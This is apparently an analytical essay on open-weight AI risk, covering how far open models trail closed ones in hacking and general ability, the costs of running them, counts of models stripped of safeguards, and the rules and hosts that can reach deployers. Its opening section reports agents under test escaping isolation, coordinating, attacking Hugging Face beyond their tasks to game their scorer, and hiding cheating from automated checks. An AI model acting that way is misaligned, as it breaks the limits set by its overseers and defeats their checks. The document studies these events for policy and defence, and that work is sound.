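A developer can lose control of a model even when no one else has its weights. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, and it meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, so that they could cheat on it. They joined in although they recognized that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

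OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI concedes in its own report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

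The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions cases similar to OpenAI's at Anthropic and dozens more across the major AI companies. Closed weights clearly don't guarantee control, and the best-documented failure so far happened inside a closed developer. Tse and colleagues could fairly cite that failure in support of their decision. But the leading developers have the most capable agents, run them in the largest numbers, and sometimes publish what went wrong.

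The incident may also be the best available evidence that removing safeguards can contribute to a loss of control. Forrester reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for hacking to measure the most they could do, and relied on isolation to contain them. When the isolation failed, the refusals that might have stopped the agents from attacking a real company were weaker than usual. It is unknown whether full refusals would have stopped them. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and training a model to refuse a criminal's request may not stop it from hacking someone as a step in its own task.

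It is also unclear whether the agents wanted to escape human control, though their motives made little practical difference to Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people but tried hard to hide their cheating from the automated scorer.

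OpenAI's control of the weights did help after the event, because the company could keep the models from other users and change how it ran them. It also gave the investigators about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had a say in what they published, but METR says the report discloses anything OpenAI removed that was important to METR's conclusions. If a private deployer's copies of an open model had broken in instead, Hugging Face could still have investigated, but it might have had no such records and nobody to ask.

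ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* lists OpenAI's planned remedies, which include stricter isolation, less internet access and more computing power for monitoring the agents' reasoning. Someone who runs their own copy of a model would have to set all of these up at their own expense. OpenAI also warned that many other models, including open ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities". If it is right, people with far smaller security teams will soon be running agents comparable to the ones OpenAI failed to contain.

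## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and what the delay allows

Lead time is the delay between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. How soon open models will match the agents that attacked Hugging Face depends on this delay. The best closed models would have about that long to prepare the world, as Scott Alexander counts on them to do.

Researchers measure lead time by giving open and closed models the same tests, finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open one, and counting the months between their releases. The scores rarely match exactly. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, eight months older, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, scored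 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was between five and eight months behind. But each score has a margin of error of several points, so if a statistical tie counts as a match, Kimi K2.6 had probably caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag was five months or less.

### Tests of hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

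The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen need only a general technical background, and eight need more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

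The longer figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading hacking model even when it was new. So "four to seven months" is the lag for the best open model, and others can be further behind.

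AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting success against a real company. AISI also doesn't take the result as a sign that open models will soon repeat the large jumps it saw in April from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

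Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3, which reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

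The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 produced the most severe kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code they like, for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. The institutes call these results preliminary and don't convert them into a lag in months. They based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run.

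Z.AI's GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 in August. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result so far for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

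### Tests of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap sometimes closed completely, as when Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model matched the best closed model for a while in 2024. From January to May 2026, the average gap was four months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a longer general lag. It rates GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

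| Evaluator | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI found a longer lag for general ability than for hacking, and Epoch AI found the opposite, so the table doesn't support a simple rule that open models are further behind on dangerous skills. It also shows no clear trend, since AISI's figures narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 while Epoch AI's general figures barely moved.

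Epoch AI's May estimate also predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and closed models have improved since then. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the index in May. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the lag. AISI compares release dates, while Epoch AI's May analysis calculates, for each day in the period, how long ago the best open model would have matched the leading model, then averages the results. If an open model matches a four-month-old closed model at release, and no better open model appears for three months, the daily lag grows to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October hacking figure as a comparison with the best closed models of "6-7 months ago", which suggests counting back from October.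 GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks by then, so if that reading is right, the lag between releases was closer to five months.

The estimated lag also depends on the definition of a match. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the scoring. If the open model needed a higher score outright, the average lag for early 2026 would be six months instead of four.

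The choice of benchmark can matter even more. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 six points below GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, which no developer could have trained for, it trailed by 36 points. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5. In a six-hour test of building attacks, however, GLM-5.3 finished 130 tasks and Mythos 5 finished 247.

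Using the same benchmarks every year doesn't solve the problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is useful only for models of a particular era. In CAISI's comparison, for example, nearly every model scored above 95% on the mathematics tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them.

Several known errors make the lag look shorter than it is. Closed developers don't always release their most capable models, so researchers can't always compare open models with the best closed ones. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. The difference between results on AISI's narrow tasks and in its simulated network suggests that short tests also hide a weakness on long tasks. Import AI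 (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, takes that difference as a sign that open models can look strong but generalise less well.

Distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, may have a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The article suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would have contained little about hacking to copy. This is only a conjecture, and even if it is correct, the protection didn't last long. GLM-5.3, launched about a month after Kimi K3, did much better on ExploitBench.

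Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models, so it says it probably underestimated them slightly. Testing a model on release day also misses gains from further training, which were large for GLM-5.2.

It is unclear whether some errors overstate or understate the gap. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the leading models seem to improve. In one such check of the narrow-task comparison, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each. AISI also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which could distort the scores of open or closed models.

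Open models probably trail closed ones in broad ability by longer than the shortest estimates suggest. The longer lag helps defenders only a little, because an attacker may need just one skill and can spend months improving an open model at it.

### What the largest models cost to run

A model that is free to download may still need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In the compressed format that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, each parameter takes one byte, so Kimi K3 would need 2,800 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes. Storing the weights alone would take 20 of these chips, or 24 in the usual servers of eight. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, 24 chips would cost $72 an hour, or about $630,000 for a year of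 continuous use.

At these prices, most individuals couldn't afford a private copy for everyday use, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could. Renting the chips for ten hours would cost only $720. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has released the weights and recommends existing software for running them, so deployers don't have to write their own.

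Fine-tuning a model can cost much more than running it. By a common rule of thumb, training every weight takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program also has to store gradients and other running totals. Kimi K3 would need 44,800 gigabytes, or more than 300 H200s, and few people can run a cluster of that size. But lighter forms of fine-tuning need far less memory, and anyone who downloads a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed pays only to run it.

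Most users don't need their own hardware because they can pay a hosting company for each request. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, on narrow tasks that both models in the pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

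Low prices can make up for some unreliability. A model that completes an attack in one run out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent runs, which would cost $920 at GLM-5.2's price. But one success in ten runs is too little data for a reliable estimate, and 19 failed attacks on a real company would probably attract attention.

Lead time therefore depends on who is trying to catch up. A group that can rent a cluster or use a hosting company gets a new open model on the day of its release, while someone who wants to run everything privately on a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model to become as good. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models that fit on consumer hardware trailed the best models by a year or less. High running costs push most users toward hosting companies, which can at least see who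 their customers are. Those costs do much less to stop the few attackers who have money and a reason to avoid being seen.

### The exposed period

Suppose that defenders need nine months to prepare for a new kind of attack, starting when a closed model first shows in public that it can carry one out. The time during which an open model has the ability and defenders aren't ready is:

exposed period = defence time − lead time

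If the lead is four to seven months, the exposed period is two to five months. It is zero if the lead is longer than the defence time.

| Defence time | 2-month lead | 4-month lead | 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | 0 |
| 3 months | 1 month | 0 | 0 |

Speeding up defence by a month shortens the exposed period as much as extending closed models' lead by a month. Z.AI's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights would shorten a five-month exposed period to four and a half months.

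Defenders don't all secure their systems on the same day. If they do so at a steady pace over nine months, 56% of systems are still exposed when the open model arrives after four months, and 22% when it arrives after seven. For every 1,000 systems, the total time they stay exposed after the model arrives is about 1,390 system-months in the first case and 220 in the second. Three more months of lead therefore cut total exposure by about 84%, even though they shorten the exposed period by only 60%, from five months to two.

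The nine-month figure is invented, and the real one varies greatly. A vaccine that took three years would leave an exposed period of 29 months even with a seven-month lead. Software makers can move much faster, but publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users of its Firefox browser. The model worked out the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. These attacks would have let an attacker read files on a victim's computer if the victim simply loaded a web page.

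Defenders have to prepare repeatedly, because each new fix gives attackers another short chance to exploit the flaw before the update arrives. Closed models' lead no longer helps, since the open model is already out. The risk depends on the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Software makers could shorten that time by shipping updates sooner or keeping fixes private until the update is ready.

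The result also depends on the starting date. Published lags are counted from the closed model's public release, but its developer has usually had it for longer. If the developer used the model internally for three months first, the lead from first internal use is seven to ten months, and a defence that takes nine months leaves an exposed period of at most two months. But only people the developer tells can use the extra three months. A hospital or a small software company learns of the danger at the public announcement and still has four to seven months.

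Internal use can also be dangerous. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In such a case, outsiders may first learn of a new capability when it is used in an attack.

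## Who runs models without safeguards, and what rules and hosts can reach

The harm that a capable open model can do also depends on how many people run it without safeguards. Safeguards can be missing because the developer published a model that refuses very little, because someone stripped out the safety training, or because a deployer kept the safety training but never set up filters or monitoring. Researchers have counted stripped models fairly thoroughly, but they know much less about who uses them and almost nothing about how many businesses run open models without filters.

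### Developers that publish weak safeguards

Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 has little protection against use for hacking or dangerous biology, even when someone runs it exactly as released. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of the model by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

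Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Two months later it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons and trained that model to reject malicious tasks, so a developer's practice can change a lot between releases.

Refusals can hinder defenders, though, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week and hospitals take longer to adapt.

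Some closed models have weak safeguards too. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both companies can still patch their models.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight leading developers. Seven of them had published the weights of at least one model. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.AI had published their most advanced models, while OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had published only less advanced ones. None of the seven had added tamper-resistant safeguards, but no known method of making safeguards tamper-resistant works reliably.

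### Counting stripped models

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags advertising that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. Three research teams have also counted such models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched models' names, tags and descriptions for words that suggest missing safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,218 models known to lack safeguards and traced which others derived from them or shared their training data.

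| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | Models on the site in July 2026 with tags that advertise removal |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | 3,471 stripped originals and 8,164 compressed copies, plus merged models and harmful datasets |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Repositories whose descriptions suggest weakened safeguards |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any |

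The counts differ mainly because they include different things. One stripped model may have several compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that they fit on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs also used GPT-5 to sort its search results and didn't check the sorting by hand. However, models labeled as stripped do generally seem to lack safeguards. Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 models and found that all lacked safeguards. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, which complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

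Hugging Face had about 2.14 million public repositories in October 2025, so even the 12,360 in the 10a Labs count would be about 0.6% of them. The share of people who use such models could be much higher or lower.

The 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues found had about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each. Only about 8% had more than 10,000 downloads. The ten most popular account for about 85 million, and the top one alone had about 20 million. Several of these ten are original releases that never had safety training, so much of the apparent demand for models with their safeguards removed is demand for well-known models whose developers added few safeguards to begin with.

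Download counts also don't show how many people run a stripped model. Sokhansanj notes that Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and that someone who rents a new cloud machine each day may download the same model each time. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, adds that automated software tests inflate the totals, especially for small models. The totals can understate use too, since a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. *The ATOM Report* still finds that download counts follow the same broad trends as other usage data, so they're probably good enough to show which models are popular.

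Applications give a better idea of what people want these models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a model without safeguards. About 37% were general chatbots and 16% were cybersecurity tools. 10a Labs classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Developers started about 30 such projects a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

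Lin and colleagues also looked at commercial websites and confirmed that 52 ran on models without safeguards. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Sex therefore seems to be a much bigger source of demand than crime, although some of the sexual material involved children. Neither study could measure private use, so both would miss criminals who were careful enough to run models privately.

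### One modifier and many users

Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight developers divides the people who might misuse a model into four tiers.

| Actor | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Run a model with existing software and copy published tricks |
| Skilled developer | Fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools |
| Professional team | Retrain a whole model, build agents around it and optimise the system |
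| Well-resourced actor | Match a developer's expertise, data, money and computing power |

The tiers matter less because people share their work. Suppose 10,000 people want a model without refusals and 1% of them can make one. If nobody shares, 100 people have the model, but once one person uploads a copy, all 10,000 can have it. Tse and colleagues therefore think how the tiers interact matters more than what any one tier can do alone.

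In the 10a Labs data, at least 1,055 accounts had published models stripped of safeguards, and 61% of them had published only one. Another group of at least 1,011 accounts made compressed copies of these models for ordinary computers. Only 24% of the accounts that stripped models also did this. Three accounts produced 52% of all the compressed copies, and one of the three takes requests from the public.

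Stripping a model of its safeguards has also become easier. Until late 2025, it required some knowledge of how language models work internally. Then a free program reduced the job to a single command, and the number of newly stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But applications built on stripped models had begun to increase months earlier, when ready-made models became easier to install. 10a Labs concludes that people build with whatever is easy to install, and that the number of stripped models matters less.

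The evidence only partly supports Tse and colleagues' expectation that the largest models will be harder to misuse because fine-tuning and running them takes substantial computing power and expertise. In early October 2026, about six weeks after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, Hugging Face took down a copy that had been stripped of its safeguards and advertised by its maker for offensive hacking. The same maker offers another copy and says it refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests.

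Cost is a bigger obstacle to running such a model than to finding one. About 41% of the models in the 10a Labs data have three to eight billion parameters, which makes them small enough for a laptop or gaming computer but far less capable than frontier models. Hosting companies could run large stripped models for anyone who pays, but most don't seem to. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked a major service that resells access to many companies' models and found that only one of its 529 models was uncensored. 10a Labs describes an exception, a company that commissioned a stripped model and sells access to one for $0.20 per million tokens.

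### Businesses that may never add filters

Ordinary companies are probably the largest group of deployers, and there is now good evidence that many use open models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, and briefed the investigators on how they did it.

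According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. The company thinks replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, could take six months.

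Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so none of this would appear in sales figures. The committees' first finding is that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. Broader estimates are rough. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites venture capitalists' guess that as many as 80% of American AI start-ups rely on Chinese open models. It also cites research by MIT and Hugging Face that found Chinese models made up 17.1% of global downloads and American models 15.8%.

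These figures don't show whether the companies added filters or monitoring. Airbnb has strong commercial reasons to check what an assistant tells its guests, and DoorDash evidently has an approval process, but a start-up with five engineers may have neither the staff nor the incentive to do the same. Developers such as Mistral publish small classifiers that screen text and images against rules written in plain language, but nobody appears to have counted how many deployers use them. This is a large gap in the evidence, because companies that neglect to add filters could easily outnumber everyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards.

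The House report is mainly about dependence on China. It calls for American developers to offer cheaper open models, but switching from a Chinese model to an American one wouldn't by itself add any filters. The recommendations headed "Know What Is Running" are more relevant to safeguards, because a company or agency that doesn't know which open models it uses can't tell which safeguards they have.

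### What European rules ask of developers and modifiers

What rules can do becomes clearer when we follow a model from its developer to its host, then to the people who modify it, and finally to whoever runs it.

The European Union's AI Act sets the most specific duties at the start of the chain. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that many legal frameworks don't yet distinguish open models from closed ones. The AI Act does, exempting providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties unless a model poses "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such a risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model. It scheduled these duties to begin in August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026.

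Developers of open models above this line have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how they can comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the code states that misuse is hard to monitor after an open release. The code encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users. These sensible measures could improve the safeguards that come with the download, but they don't require anyone who downloads a model to keep its safeguards in place.

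The Act can also apply to someone who modifies a model. If the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, that person becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. On a plain reading, this could include someone who removes the refusals from a model that can explain how to make weapons. But the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use the computing power spent on the modification as the main indicator, and set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

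For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Removing safeguards takes far less. In their attack on filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 305 million tokens, which is a great deal more than most people use to remove refusals. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. On a model with a trillion parameters, the same attack would take

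6 × 10¹² × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ operations,

or about one part in 1,800 of the threshold. Erasing the refusal direction takes no training at all. The threshold makes sense as a way to spare small businesses that adapt a model for their own use, since they shouldn't have to act like a frontier laboratory. It also spares nearly everyone who strips one.

### Voluntary commitments in the United States

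The United States relies on voluntary measures. A White House framework arranged reviews of certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reported that it didn't cover open ones. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under a later White House accord, signed in September 2026.

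Several of the six publish open weights, so better internal checks could improve some of the models that people download. But the six don't include Z.AI, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models are among the most capable open ones and the most popular with American businesses. Safety teams and auditors also examine what a company does with its own models, and have no authority over copies that other people run.

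China, where these four developers are based, has rules for generative AI that cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe them as mostly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, told reporters that the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A Chinese developer could therefore follow Chinese law and still release a model like GLM-5.2.

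### What hosts can remove

Most people get open models from a few hosting websites, so these hosts can reach many more deployers than a developer can. Tse and colleagues say that after the weights are released, these hosts and downstream deployers are the main parties still able to check customers' identities and monitor use.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The word "designed" means the policy may not cover a model that refuses nothing, which will write malicious code on request even if its maker never intended that. The developer of one program for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made such programs possible, said "I honestly feel a bit torn". Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3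 copy that its maker had openly advertised for attacks, but it left up others with similar descriptions and didn't explain why.

Hugging Face mostly acts on complaints instead of screening models before publication, according to Lin and colleagues. Only 16.5% of the models they identified were labeled as not suitable for all audiences.

Even a strict host would struggle to remove these models through takedowns. In the 10a Labs data, each original model with its safeguards stripped had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, usually under other people's accounts, so removing only the original leaves about 70% of the versions available. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to at least one of five other platforms.

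A host could be more effective by focusing on the few accounts that do most of the repackaging. One of the three largest, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of its models are still available elsewhere. Another account hosts more than 26,000 models, and only a small share are stripped of safeguards, so banning it would also remove many harmless ones. Screening each upload would avoid this problem, but with some expense and some mistakes.

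Determined people would still find models without safeguards if hosts stopped offering them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that skilled criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the resulting models to everybody. This seems right, because if hosts do offer them, an ordinary user would find one on the first page of search results.

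*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that commercial distributors of open models share legal responsibility for foreseeable harm, following the EU's revised product liability rules, which already cover software. This could affect a company that sells access to a model with its safeguards removed, but it would have less effect on a hobbyist who gives one away.

### Licence terms that get lost

Developers can also attach conditions to the weights. Some use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, and others write their own. Meta's Llama licence, for example, forbids certain uses and restricts very large companies, as TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains.

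A licence deters only people who fear being sued. For example, Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, which the licence forbade. Lin and colleagues examined 52 websites and found that at least 25.5% of the models behind them were being used in breach of their licences.

Deployers who want to comply often can't find out what the terms are. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined those 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories. They began with 1,916 models that carried ethical restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants, which other people had made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing them. With each step away from the original, fewer models still displayed the restrictions. The decline roughly follows

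share still displaying restrictions = 2^(−h / 1.31),

where h is the number of steps. On this curve, 59% of models display the restrictions after one step, 35% after two and 7% after five.

Xu and colleagues also found that an outsider could use public information to work out which restrictions apply for only 38% of models after one step, and 9% after seven. A missing label doesn't cancel the original terms, so a business may be breaking a licence without knowing it. Makers of merged models gave them a more permissive licence 6.6% of the time when only some of the parent models had restrictions, compared with 4.5% when all of them did.

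This loss isn't inevitable in open projects. Xu and colleagues found a much weaker decline among Python software packages, which list the packages they depend on in a machine-readable form. In their simulations of remedies for models, having each model inherit its parent's terms worked only with nearly complete enforcement, because many chains begin with a model that states no terms. Requiring every uploader to declare some terms helped even with moderate enforcement. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper based on 500 model descriptions, similarly recommends that developers publish a description, a use policy and a licence that work together.

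Such reforms would mainly help companies that already want to follow the rules. There are probably many of these companies, so the reforms are worth making, but a clearer licence won't deter someone who removes a model's safeguards to commit fraud.

### Who is left

| Measure | Developer | Host | Modifier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The largest models | No | Only after very heavy retraining | No |
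| White House accord | Six American companies | No | No | No |
| Host policies | If it publishes there | Yes | If they upload there | If they download there |
| Licence terms | Writes them | Can display them | If the terms survive and someone sues | If the terms survive and someone sues |

The measures are weakest in the last column, which is the one that matters for universal adoption. None of them requires an ordinary business to put filters or monitoring around an open model.

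Stronger laws, contracts and hosting policies could still cover most deployers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000, 700 use open models through a hosting company, 200 are businesses that run their own copies, and 100 are private users who download anonymously. If hosting companies imposed safeguards on 95% of their customers, law and contracts led 80% of the businesses to use them, and 5% of the private users kept them by choice, 830 of the 1,000 would be covered. Private users are a tenth of the group but would make up 95 of the 170 without safeguards.

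Actual coverage is presumably well below 83%, since hosts remove few models and no one checks what businesses run. Better enforcement would make careless companies comply first, because they are easy to find and have a business to lose. Many of those still running models without safeguards would be harmless, such as hobbyists, writers of erotic fiction and security researchers. But the group would also include criminals who can remove safeguards themselves, states that foreign regulators have no power over, and anyone who already has a copy on their own machine.
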